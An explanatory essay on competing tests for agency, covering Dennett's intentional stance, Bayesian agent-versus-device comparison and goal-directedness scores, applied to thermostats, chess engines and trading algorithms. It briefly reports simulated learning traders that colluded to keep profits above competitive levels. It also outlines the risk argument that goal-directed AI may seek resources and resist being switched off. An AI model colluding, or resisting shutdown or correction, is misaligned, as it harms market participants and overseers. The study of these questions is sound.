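# Chess engines, thermostats and trading algorithms: where tests for agency disagree

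## The three machines and the three kinds of test

In philosophy and AI research, an agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals. A tool is a system that serves the ends of its user or maker and pursues no goals of its own. Hardly anyone disputes that a person is an agent and a hammer is a tool, but philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what a system needs, beyond behavior that looks aimed at something, to count as an agent. They have proposed several tests for agency, or rules for deciding which systems are agents. A test's verdict is its result for a particular system.

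Tests for agency give conflicting results for three kinds of machine. A thermostat seems to pursue a goal when it holds a room at a steady temperature, but its mechanism is very simple. A game engine, such as a chess program, works through long sequences of moves in advance but acts only on a board. Banks and funds build trading algorithms as tools, and some can learn to behave strategically. Much of the disagreement depends on how each machine works.

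### Thermostats

A thermostat is a feedback controller, a device that measures a quantity and acts to bring it back to a set value. It has a sensor, a set value and a switch. In many older models the sensor is a strip of two metals that expand at different rates. The strip bends as the room warms or cools, and the bending opens or closes the heater's electrical contact. Newer models use an electronic sensor and a short program.

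Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 °C. The simplest rule would turn the heater on below 20 °C and off above it. The course page *Relay Control* explains that this rule causes "chattering", in which a little sensor noise can flip the heater on and off in quick succession when the temperature hovers at the set value. One remedy is a switching band around the set value. With a band of half a degree either way, the heater comes on when the temperature falls below 19.5 °C and goes off when it rises above 20.5 °C. Between those temperatures, it stays as it was.

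If the room starts at 18 °C, the heater is on, and it stays on until the room reaches 20.5 °C. It then turns off and stays off until the room cools to 19.5 °C. At 20 °C the heater may therefore be on or off, depending on which of these two thresholds the temperature reached last. The thermostat keeps no information about the past except whether the heater is currently on.

A control engineering textbook from Pearson describes this cycle in a house while the outside temperature stays at 50 °F. At 6 a.m. the thermostat's setting jumps from 55 °F to 65 °F. The furnace heats the house to 65 °F, and the temperature then cycles around that value, falling much more slowly than it rises because the house is well insulated. The thermostat contains no figure for the insulation, the weather or the power of the furnace. It still works when these change, within limits, because it responds to the measured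 temperature whatever the cause.

In AI research, a policy is a system's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. The thermostat's whole policy is the rule about 19.5 and 20.5. Its action space, the set of outputs it can produce, has two members, on and off.

### Game engines

A chess engine has a far larger policy, and no programmer could write it out move by move. Shannon (1950) explained why in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* and proposed a design that leading engines still follow in outline. In principle, a computer could play perfectly by following every line of play to the end and working backward. But a typical position has about 30 legal moves, and Shannon estimated that a 40-move game has about 10^120 possible lines. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

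The practical alternative is to look ahead a limited distance and then estimate how good the resulting positions are. The engine looks ahead by tree search, which means working through possible moves and replies and comparing where they lead in order to choose a move. It estimates with an evaluation function, a rule for scoring positions. Shannon's sample function gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, and subtracts the opponent's total from the engine's own. It takes off half a point for each weak pawn of certain kinds and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. The king counts 200, more than everything else put together, so checkmate, the object of the game, enters the calculation as a very large number.

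A small tree shows how search and evaluation combine. The engine has two moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The scores are from the engine's side, so the opponent's best reply is the one with the lowest score.

| Engine's move | Score after one reply | Score after the other reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −2 | −2 |
| B | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The engine picks move B, even though the highest score in the tree, +3, comes after move A. A competent opponent would answer A with the reply worth −2, so A is worth −2. By the same reasoning, B is worth 0, which is higher. This procedure, called minimax, takes the minimum score over the opponent's replies to each move, then the maximum over the engine's own moves. A real engine repeats it through many layers of move and reply. When programmers say that the engine "picks" B, they mean only that the program outputs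 B.

Two refinements make this workable. Shannon noticed that the scores mean little in the middle of an exchange. Just after White captures a queen, White seems to be a queen ahead, even though Black is about to recapture. Engines therefore play out captures before they apply the evaluation function. They also skip branches that cannot affect the choice, a technique called alpha-beta pruning. In the tree above, suppose the engine examines B first and finds that it guarantees 0. If it then finds the reply to A worth −2, it can drop A without scoring the other reply, because A can guarantee no more than −2.

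For decades human experts wrote the evaluation functions, but now a neural network usually scores the positions. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer sets by training on examples. The developers of the free engine Stockfish removed the last of their handwritten evaluation in Stockfish 16.1, and they trained the network in Stockfish 19, released in 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search, but with the network's scores instead of handwritten ones. Stockfish 18 could already search more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, and it was stronger than any human even on old machines.

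AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, searches differently. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network that takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value, which is the expected result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program then simulates a series of continuations, favoring moves that the network rates as probable, moves that have led to good values so far, and moves it has rarely tried. For the opponent's turns, it uses the same network with the roles reversed, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). It calculates each move's value by averaging over the simulations that passed through that move, whereas an alpha-beta engine would take the worst case.

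Averaging still favors B in the small tree above, even though the plain averages for A and B are both +0.5. The simulations do not spread evenly, because the simulated opponent favors replies that are good for the opponent. If nine out of ten simulations through A go to the reply worth −2, A averages −1.5. If nine out of ten through B go to the reply worth 0, B averages +0.1. The search then spends more and more of its simulations on B, and in match play AlphaZero makes the move that its search has visited most.

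Silver and colleagues average the network's scores because these are sometimes badly wrong. They argue that minimax tends to carry the largest errors up to the final choice, while averaging lets them cancel. Their program searched about 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for the Stockfish of that time, and did not lose any of the 100 games in a match between the two.

DeepMind trained AlphaZero's network by reinforcement learning, which means training a policy by trial and error on a numerical reward. The only reward was the result of each game. DeepMind gave the program the rules of chess but no example games. It started with random parameters and played about 44 million games against itself in nine hours. After each game, the training procedure adjusted the parameters to bring the network's predicted values closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to those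 the search had arrived at. Training of this kind normally ends before people put a system to use. After that, a chess engine still searches afresh at every move, but the parameters of the network that guides the search stay fixed.

The only output of all this computation that affects the game is a legal move. AlphaZero's network assigns probabilities to 4,672 conceivable chess moves, and the program sets the probability of every illegal one to zero before it chooses. Other engines exchange text messages with a separate program that displays the board. Meyer-Kahlen's *UCI (=universal chess interface)* specifies the format of these messages. The engine must wait for the command "go" before it searches, and it then replies with "bestmove" and a pair of squares. During the search, it may report the depth reached and the score found. It does not play the move even on its own internal board until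 the other program tells it to.

### Trading algorithms

"Trading algorithm" covers programs that differ from one another at least as much as a thermostat differs from a chess engine. The simplest ones carry out an order that a person has already chosen. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, surveyed such programs in the currency market. *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020) gives the example of a client who wants to sell 60 million US dollars for Japanese yen. A single sale of that size could push the price down before it was complete. An execution algorithm can instead spread the order evenly over an hour, selling 1 million dollars a minute. Current versions vary the timing a little so that other traders cannot predict the next sale, and they may run slightly ahead of or behind schedule to get a better price. The client has fixed the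 currencies, the amount and the direction, and the program controls only when and how each piece is sold. In 2020, programs of this broad type handled an estimated 10 to 20 percent of currency trading for immediate delivery, or 200 to 400 billion dollars a day.

A market-making algorithm quotes one price at which it will buy and a slightly higher one at which it will sell, and its owner earns the difference, called the bid-ask spread. The program might buy dollars at 149.98 yen and sell them at 150.02. The main danger is a lopsided position. If customers mostly sell, the owner ends up holding dollars that may lose value. A simple fixed rule deals with this by lowering both quotes whenever the holding grows, say to 149.96 and 150.00, which discourages sellers and attracts buyers until the holding shrinks. BIS says such programs typically work to bring the owner's net position back to zero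 or close to it. The market maker is therefore a feedback controller too, but it regulates a stock of currency instead of a temperature.

With reinforcement learning, no one writes the trading rule. In 2020 BIS found that currency firms mostly used machine learning to tune a program's settings in advance, and seldom let a program change its own decision rule while trading. Learning has since moved closer to the trading itself. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) cite a Nasdaq system that uses reinforcement learning and has the US securities regulator's approval. They also studied learning traders in a simulated market, where every step can be observed.

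Each of their programs keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for each of 15 order sizes. A situation consists of the last price, the asset's last true value and its present true value. With 31 possible prices and 10 possible levels for each true value, the table has 3,100 rows and 46,500 entries. Each entry estimates the profit from placing that order in that situation, including later profits at a discount. In every round the program looks up its situation and usually places the order with the highest entry. It then uses what it earned to update that order's entry, moving it 1 percent of the way toward the new evidence. If the entry was 10 and the new evidence points to 14, the entry becomes 10.04.

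The program sometimes places a random order instead of using the table, because otherwise it would never gather data on untried orders. Under the schedule Dou and colleagues used, it still does this about 61 percent of the time after a million rounds and less than 1 percent of the time after ten million. It starts with no information about how the market sets prices or how many competitors it faces. The researchers supplied the reward, the list of possible orders and the updating method, and the program developed its policy through repeated trading. In some settings, two such programs learned to collude, keeping their joint profits above the competitive level without communicating.

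### Behavioral, mechanistic and design-intent tests

Someone who applies a behavioral test looks only at what a system does and how well they can predict it by assuming the system has goals. The best-known version is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer treats the system as if it had beliefs and desires and predicts that it will act rationally on them.

The result of a mechanistic test depends on how a system arrives at its actions, so two systems that behave identically can receive different verdicts. Shannon considered, and dismissed as unfeasible, a machine with a "dictionary" of the correct move for each of roughly 10^43 chess positions. It would play as well as a machine that searched every line to the end, but it would look up each move without comparing alternatives.

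A design-intent test is based on a system's history, specifically what the system is for and who gave it that purpose. If its makers built it to serve their ends or a customer's, that counts in favor of calling it a tool, however sophisticated it is. On this approach, an agent needs purposes of its own.

Each of the three kinds includes several tests. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) lists seven earlier accounts of what an agent is and adds its own. Some of the earlier accounts require very little, such as behavior that adapts to achieve an objective. The most demanding, from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, requires self-awareness, planning and four other traits.

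### Why the classification matters

AI safety researchers have a practical reason to care which systems are agents, because some of their arguments about risk apply to agents and are thought not to apply to tools. Kenton and colleagues mention two such arguments. The first is that goal-directed behavior can become harmful in circumstances the designers did not foresee, since the system keeps pursuing its goal there. The second is that agents with very different goals may all seek resources and their own preservation, because more money or computing power makes nearly any goal easier to reach, and a system can't pursue its goal once it is switched off.

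Both arguments start from the premise that the system itself pursues a goal. Without that premise the arguments fail, which is part of the appeal of building AI as a tool, as Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2012. A tool can still do damage, through a fault or in the hands of a careless or malicious user, but those dangers call for different precautions. A mistake in classifying a system therefore affects every conclusion that depends on the classification. Kenton and colleagues complain that modelers in their own field often assume which parts of a system are agents, and that their safety analyses can go wrong as a result.

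Easy cases don't help much in choosing between the tests. All three tests class people as agents, because goals predict people's behavior well, people weigh the likely results of what they do, and they have purposes that no manufacturer gave them. Kenton and colleagues' example of a clear non-agent is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water perfectly, but it doesn't weigh the results of what it does, it has no purposes, and we don't need to assume it has a goal to predict that it will stay where it is.

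People have all the proposed marks of agency at once, so studying people can't show which marks matter. Each of the three machines has only some of them. A thermostat makes steady corrections with almost no inner process behind them. A chess engine compares millions of outcomes, but its programmers chose the goal it pursues. The learning trader follows a policy that nobody wrote, although a person specified the reward that shaped it. The three kinds of test therefore can't all agree about these machines, and anyone who defends one kind of test also has to defend its verdicts on them.

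## First view: an agent is whatever is best predicted by giving it goals

A person playing chess against a computer can try to predict its next move in three ways, which *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) calls stances. From the physical stance, the player applies the laws of physics to the state of the hardware and traces the electrical signals to the printed reply. From the design stance, the player ignores the hardware, assumes that the program runs as written and follows its instructions step by step. From the intentional stance, the player ignores the program as well, asks which move would be best for someone who wants to win and can see the board, and expects the computer to make that move.

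The design stance gives the wrong prediction if the machine has broken down, which only the physical stance could have predicted. The intentional stance also fails if a weakness in the program makes the computer play a bad move that no sensible opponent would expect. Dennett admitted that intentional stance predictions were precarious, but he thought they were a human's best hope against the strongest programs of the day. Tracing the physics was hopeless in practice, and the programs had grown too complex for even their own designers to follow.

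In 1971 Dennett meant this as a modest claim about method. He did not say that the computer really had beliefs and desires. An opponent who preferred to speak of its "information" and "goal specifications" would predict the same moves. No stance was the correct one, and the same person might take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when improving its program and the physical stance when repairing the machine.

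Ten years later, Dennett (1981) went much further in *True Believers*, arguing that any system whose behavior the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively has beliefs in the fullest sense, and that there is nothing more to having them. Applied to agency, this means that a system is an agent if and only if an observer predicts it best by giving it goals. Dennett used the stance on people, birds, clams and chess computers. Like the computer scientist John McCarthy, he also used it on thermostats, though he called them a degenerate case.

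This view fits ordinary practice, since nobody examines a colleague's brain before concluding that she wants a promotion. It also allows very different mechanisms to serve the same goal. Stich (2011), in the critical essay *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, explains another advantage that mattered to Dennett. Many philosophers tie each belief to a particular kind of brain state or mental program, so a discovery in neuroscience could show that people have no beliefs. If having beliefs only requires being predictable in the right way, neuroscience poses no such risk.

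The view also implies that Shannon's imaginary machine, which looks up perfect chess moves in a dictionary, would be just as much an agent as a machine that searched for the same moves, because an opponent would predict both equally well. Some will find this hard to accept.

### The lectern and the Martians

Almost anything seems predictable in this way if the observer picks the goal afterward. Dennett raised this problem himself, using the lectern he was speaking from as an example. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern with that belief and desire would stay put. This is how the lectern behaves, so if it counts as an agent, everything else does too.

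He replied that attributing beliefs and desires to the lectern doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. Everybody already knew that it would stay where it was, and he had chosen its goal to fit that. But an opponent who assumes that a chess computer wants to win learns something new. A typical position has dozens of legal moves, but perhaps half a dozen are any good, and the computer will probably make one of those.

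Giving a system goals can help us predict its behavior even when we can't predict its exact actions. No human can reliably work out which move Stockfish will choose in a difficult position, because anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish. But its opponent can be confident that it won't give away its queen for nothing, and that it will win. Dennett made the same point about stock traders. The intentional stance seldom reveals exactly what a trader will buy and sell, but it can support a confident prediction that she won't buy shares in utilities today.

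But if agency depends on a gain in prediction, it seems to depend on who is predicting. An engineer who understands a thermostat can't predict it any better by giving it desires. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians so intelligent that they could predict every human movement from physics alone, just as the engineer can predict the thermostat from its mechanism. It would seem to follow that humans are agents for one another but not for the Martians.

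Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. He could have placed the order using countless other movements or words, with the same effect on the market. Martians who could not see that each of these would be an order for 500 shares would fail to understand why so many different physical events lead to the same result.

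In a second example, a woman answers the telephone and asks the caller to pick up some wine on the way home, since he is bringing his boss to dinner. A human who overhears her predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating the whole journey, including the driver's braking to avoid a collision at a crossing five miles away. The human's prediction would look like magic to a Martian who knew nothing of beliefs and desires.

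Dennett concluded that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that its success or failure is "perfectly objective". The argument works for the stockbroker but much less well for the thermostat. Thermostats with metal strips and thermostats with electronic sensors share a pattern, since both bring a room back to a set temperature. But an engineer can fully describe that pattern by calling them feedback controllers and stating the set temperature, so adding beliefs and desires explains nothing more.

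### Evidence of agency or a definition of it

Christian List, a philosopher at LMU Munich, objects in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025) that Dennett's definition makes agency seem to depend on the observer. He keeps Dennett's method, but treats it as a source of evidence for agency rather than a definition of it. On his view, if an observer can explain a system well from the intentional stance, that is evidence that the system really is an agent, and the evidence is especially strong if no other explanation works. A driving licence is similarly evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't what makes them able to.

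The difference matters because evidence can mislead. Dennett imagined discovering that some "people" are organic puppets that Martians operate by remote control. Stich objected that goals and beliefs predict the puppets' behavior as well as anyone else's, so on Dennett's definition the discovery should change nothing. Yet Stich would not count the puppets as believers or moral agents, and he notes that Dennett seems to agree. List's version can accommodate this, because the receivers in the puppets' heads would outweigh the earlier evidence. A defender of Dennett could reply that the goals are real but belong to the Martians. But finding that out requires looking at where the behavior comes from, which a purely behavioral test doesn't allow.

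List's main subject is free will, which he thinks requires a system to be an agent, have alternatives to choose from and control what it does. He considers the objection that his account would give free will even to a simple chess computer. The computer scores every legal move on some objective function and plays the best one, so it appears to have options, a goal and a choice.

List replies that a second description works equally well. The computer can be described as a deterministic system whose states are the possible board positions, with a fixed rule that takes each position to exactly one next position. This description contains no goals, options or choices. A thermostat, too, can be described either as a simple agent that "chooses" to heat the room or as a mechanical device. List treats a system as a choice-making agent only if doing so explains it clearly better than the alternatives.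 Since the mechanical descriptions of both machines are feasible, and by some standards simpler, he does not count either as a choice-making agent.

His verdict on the thermostat is sound, because the one-sentence rule about 19.5 and 20.5 degrees predicts everything the thermostat does. Dennett would still apply the stance, but he conceded that for a simple thermostat it only helps people who don't know how the device works.

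The verdict on the chess computer is weaker. A rule that takes each position to the next exists, but it would be far too long to write out. The practical way to state it is that the computer makes the move with the highest score, which reintroduces the goal. List mentions this problem in a footnote. He also says that a system too complex for any practicable non-intentional explanation could qualify as an agent. A program that looks one move ahead would fail that condition, but a modern engine with a neural network might well meet it.

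Running a second copy of the engine predicts its moves perfectly without any mention of goals, but it doesn't explain much. List says that good explanations tell people why one thing happened instead of another. In Dennett's example, a computer declines to take a knight because it would eventually lose a rook by doing so. A second copy would also decline the knight, but running it wouldn't show why. By List's standard, goals explain a strong chess engine better than a catalogue of its responses does, so his verdict on the thermostat doesn't apply to the engine.

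### Comparing agents with devices

Neither philosopher says how to measure whether goals explain a system better. Mistakes are also a problem for this view. Stich describes a boy at a lemonade stand who gives a customer too little change. The customer assumes that he is bad at sums, not that he has odd beliefs about coins or wants to cheat. A theory that treats agents as perfectly rational can't explain the mistake this way, so it needs to allow for error.

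Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, addressed both problems with probability theory. They describe a device by a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues with occasional errors. An observer starts with even odds between the two kinds of explanation, watches the system, and updates by Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behavior) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

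M_agent is how probable the behavior was, before it happened, under the agent explanations taken together. To calculate it, the observer works out how probable the behavior would be for an agent with each possible goal, then averages the results, giving some goals more weight than others. M_device is the same kind of average over possible rules.

The researchers tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. The device explanations were rules that choose the triangle's next step based on its last step and what is directly in front of it. The agent explanations were goals, one for reaching each balloon. Each number in the table is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that one kind of explanation assigned to the triangle's path. Lower numbers are better, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

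| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, slightly |

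The straight path favors an agent by more than 900 to 1. The 66-step path shows that an agent can be far from perfect, since the balloon was hard to reach and a simple rule would rarely have reached it. The path with the change of direction favors an agent only if the observer allows for agents that change their goals. Otherwise, the number for the agent explanation rises from 30.3 to 92.1, and the path favors a device.

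Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge", because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the set value" are about equally simple. They consider the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, a much better candidate for agency. The network can play Go well without tree search, and a mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The same reasoning favors treating Dou and colleagues' trained trader as an agent, if its orders are close to the most profitable ones. Its policy is a list of 3,100 responses, and "it seeks profit" would summarize most of them.

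This comparison depends heavily on how the observer weighs simplicity. One natural method halves an explanation's weight for every additional bit needed to state it. A device can be any computer program, including one that contains a planner and a goal. Such a program makes the same predictions as the agent explanation and is longer only by the fixed length of the planner. Under this method, that extra length limits the agent explanation's advantage, however long the observer watches.

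Orseau and colleagues therefore consider a method that also penalizes programs for long computation. It creates the opposite problem. Nearly everything may start to look like an agent, because the agent explanations aren't penalized for the computation their planning takes. The researchers suggest compensating by counting the length of each goal twice. None of these choices is obviously right, and they accept that the resulting probability is subjective. Two observers who agree on the weights will get the same answer, but they can't tell from the behavior alone which weights to use.

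### Measuring goal-directedness in nats

A later paper, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), replaces the choice between agent and device with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The score measures how much better an observer predicts a system by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random.

The calculation starts with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how well it meets the supposed goal. For every level of success that is possible, the observer finds the most random policy that achieves it. These policies serve as models of agents with the same goal and different degrees of skill, and they assume nothing else about how the agent behaves. The observer then picks the model that best predicts the real system and compares it with a uniform guess:

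MEG = max over p of E[ Σ ( ln p(action | observation) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here p is one of the model policies, n is the number of available actions, E is the average over the system's actual behavior, and the sum runs over the system's decisions. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

For a single decision, the model policies give each action a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the action's expected utility and β represents skill. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes increasingly likely.

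Suppose a thermostat picks the right action 90 percent of the time in situations where only one of its two actions is right. The right action has a utility of +1 and the wrong one −1. The best model assigns the right action a probability of 0.9, which requires β = ln 3, or about 1.10. Its average log probability is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325, compared with ln(1/2) = −0.693 for a uniform guess. The score is the difference, 0.368.

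| System | Available actions | Score per decision (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, always right | 2 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Thermostat, right 90% of the time | 2 | 0.37 |
| Thermostat, right 80% of the time | 2 | 0.19 |
| Thermostat, right half the time | 2 | 0 |
| Thermostat, always wrong | 2 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Engine that finds the single best move | 30 | ln 30 ≈ 3.4 |
| Engine that makes one of ten equally good best moves | 30 | ln 3 ≈ 1.1 |

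The 80 percent figure matches MacDermott and colleagues' own example, a mouse that runs toward cheese four times out of five. A thermostat that is always wrong gets a perfect score because the definition also allows negative values of β. Getting everything wrong is as unlikely to be an accident as getting everything right. The researchers note that anyone who dislikes this result can give negative scores to systems that do worse than chance.

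The engine's score of 3.4 is an upper limit that assumes exactly one best move, but in many chess positions several moves lead to the same result with perfect play. Nobody could calculate the engine's true score, because nobody knows the best move in most positions. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that the calculation may be intractable for large problems, and they have tested it only on small ones.

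The score measures how much evidence the behavior provides for a goal over pure chance. A system with more options can provide more evidence with each decision, so the scores don't show that a chess engine is five times as much of an agent as a thermostat. Both machines get the highest score possible for them. The evidence also adds up over time, so five correct decisions by the thermostat total 3.5 nats, slightly more than one perfect chess move.

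Random exploration lowers the score too. After a million rounds, about 61 percent of the orders from Dou and colleagues' trader are still random. At that point it can score at most about 0.5 nats, if the random orders are spread evenly over its 15 order sizes and each order counts as a separate decision. Once only 1 percent of its orders are random, it can score up to about 2.6 nats. The reward and the updating method have not changed, so the rise comes from greater consistency and skill.

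MEG's biggest limitation is that it compares a system's behavior only with chance, which any reliable mechanism will beat. Orseau and colleagues instead compare describing a system as an agent with describing it as a simple device, and for a thermostat the agent description barely does as well. Even the lectern can score well on MEG, depending on which actions the observer lists. If "stay" is the only action, the lectern scores ln 1 = 0. If the observer adds "move" and supposes that the lectern wants to stay, it scores 0.69, the same as a perfect thermostat. A high MEG score therefore can't settle whether a system is an agent in Dennett's sense, because he answered the lectern objection by requiring that goals improve on what observers could already predict without them.

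### How much depends on the description

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. Several of their examples change the mouse story. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so every path is as good as every other, and a mouse that wanders at random behaves just like a mouse doing its best to find cheese. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed toward anything it can't influence.

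The formula gives a different result. If every policy achieves the same utility, the most random policy that achieves it is the uniform one. The uniform guess is then the only model, so the score is 0 whatever the mouse does. MacDermott and colleagues prove this for any goal that a system's decisions can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard concede in a footnote that the score is 0, but they point out that 0 is also the highest possible score in that grid, so all behaviors come out equally goal-directed. The behaviors do score equally, but giving them all 0 is reasonable if the score measures evidence.

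This measure can still miss goals. A hungry mouse and an indifferent one both score 0 in the empty grid, and a working thermostat scores 0 for room temperature once someone disconnects the heater. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence of goals doesn't show a lack of goals.

In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the result depends on how the modeler formalizes the situation, since the mouse does make choices that lead through different states. The proof also covers this case, provided all those states have the same utility. If the modeler decides that arriving sooner is better, the mouse's choices matter and the score can rise above 0. This change in the score isn't a defect, because the modeler has changed the goal.

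The objection about how finely to describe a goal is much harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or simply food. It may want to eat the cheese now or only to have it. Many of these goals lead to the same predictions about its behavior, and the observer has to choose among them before calculating anything.

An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. A simulated agent on a 4-by-10 grid had to reach a goal region without being blown over a cliff. When the region was one square, the best policy scored 37.8 for the goal of reaching it. When the researchers enlarged the region to three squares, the best policy's score fell to 16.8, because more policies now did well. But the agent still headed for the nearest part of the region, and when an algorithm searched for the utility function that best fitted this behavior, the score was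 33.6. The same behavior thus provided twice as much evidence for a narrow goal that nobody had set as for the broad goal the policy was built to achieve.

One of their theorems leads to a similar result for chess. If an intermediate outcome completely determines how a system's decisions affect a later one, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the later one. The final position on the board determines who has won, so a chess engine scores at least as high for reaching certain final positions as for winning. The score therefore can't show which is its goal.

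Any system that always responds to the same input in the same way gets a perfect score if its goal is taken to be producing its own outputs. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only goals about outcomes in the environment, excluding the system's own actions. This rule is sensible, but the observer still has to decide which outcomes to include.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the method treats a system as a lone agent in an environment that doesn't respond to it. They imagine two mice competing for cheese. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The best choice for each mouse depends on how the other chooses, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. If the rival follows a fixed policy, an observer can avoid this problem by treating the rival as part of the environment. That would work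 for a trading algorithm in a market of fixed programs, but not while its competitors are still learning.

These objections show that behavior alone doesn't single out one goal as the system's true goal. But the score is still objective in a limited sense, because observers who agree on the available actions, the outcomes and the utility function will all calculate the same one. Dennett claimed little more than this. He allowed that two interpretations of a person might work equally well, but held that how well each one works is a matter of fact. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. The objections are a bigger problem for List, who thinks that successful explanation is evidence of a real capacity inside the system, because behavior that fits many goals equally well is poor evidence for any particular one.

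An observer can sometimes distinguish between candidate goals by changing the circumstances. In an ordinary house, "keep the room at 20 °C" and "keep the sensor at 20 °C" predict a thermostat's behavior equally well. If someone puts a hot lamp next to the thermostat, the heater stays off while the room gets cold, and only the goal about the sensor still predicts what happens. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score covers only observed conditions. They suggest that interventions like this one might distinguish true goals from those that merely fit the observed behavior. Kenton and colleagues use such interventions to test whether a system adapts when its actions have different effects.

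## Second view: an agent chooses actions by their expected results

On the second view, an agent chooses its actions because of the results it expects. A rock that blocks a pipe produces an excellent result, but that result has nothing to do with why the rock is that size, so the rock isn't an agent. Good results can't establish that something chose its actions this way, since luck, habit and other people's planning can produce them too.

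On this view, therefore, Shannon's machine that searches for its chess moves can be an agent, but his dictionary of the same moves can't, because it never computes where they lead. Dennett's view treats the two machines alike.

Some holders of this view look inside a system for a process that predicts and compares outcomes. Others change the results of the system's actions and watch whether it acts differently, without examining its internals.

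### Looking inside for models and plans

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, set three requirements for an agent. It must build a model of the world, use the model to work out the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably take the action with the highest expected utility. Their example is someone who can walk to campus or take the bus, and who thinks there is an 80 percent chance of rain. Getting wet is worth −10 to her and the exercise is worth +5, so walking is worth −5 if it rains and +5 if it doesn't. The expected utility of walking is therefore:

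0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3

She takes the bus if its expected utility is higher than −3. Adlam and colleagues want to capture what people do when they deliberate, but admit that people seldom calculate expected utility precisely and that other fields may need other definitions of agency.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022) uses a looser standard called "agentic planning". A system meets it if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco is a typical case, whereas pulling a hand away from a hot stove is more like a reflex. Carlsmith prefers the word "planning" because people readily say a microwave is "trying" to warm their food but are less tempted to say it is planning to.

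A planner in Carlsmith's sense only has to come close enough to choosing actions by their modeled outcomes that an observer can predict its behavior on that basis. It doesn't need to have an explicit formula for its objective or to maximize expected utility. This standard avoids a dispute about whether human brains literally choose actions this way. But it also makes successful prediction part of the test again, so it is harder to distinguish from Dennett's view. It suits Carlsmith's purpose of forecasting what powerful AI systems might do, but is less helpful for deciding whether a dictionary of chess moves is an agent.

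Ngo's 2020 list of six traits is much more demanding. He treats each trait as a matter of degree and describes what a system might be like without it.

| Trait | What it involves | Example of a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and affects it | A physics model whose picture of the world leaves out the model itself |
| Planning | Considering many possible sequences of actions, including long ones | A question-answering system that considers only one form of plan |
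| Consequentialism | Judging plans by the value of their outcomes | A person who follows a moral rule whatever the outcome |
| Scale | Taking account of distant and long-term effects | A system that cares only about small, local events |
| Coherence | Working as a whole toward the plan it judges best | A person with conflicting desires |
| Flexibility | Changing plans as circumstances change | A system that can carry out a plan but can't rethink it |

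Ngo thinks a calculator probably has none of these traits. A GPS navigator has a little consequentialism, because it changes the route when traffic builds up. He drew up the list to identify systems that might seek power to achieve their goals, so it describes a dangerous kind of agent better than it describes a minimal one. It would be too strict as a minimum standard, since people often lack consequentialism and coherence. Kenton and colleagues also point out that each trait can be interpreted in different ways.

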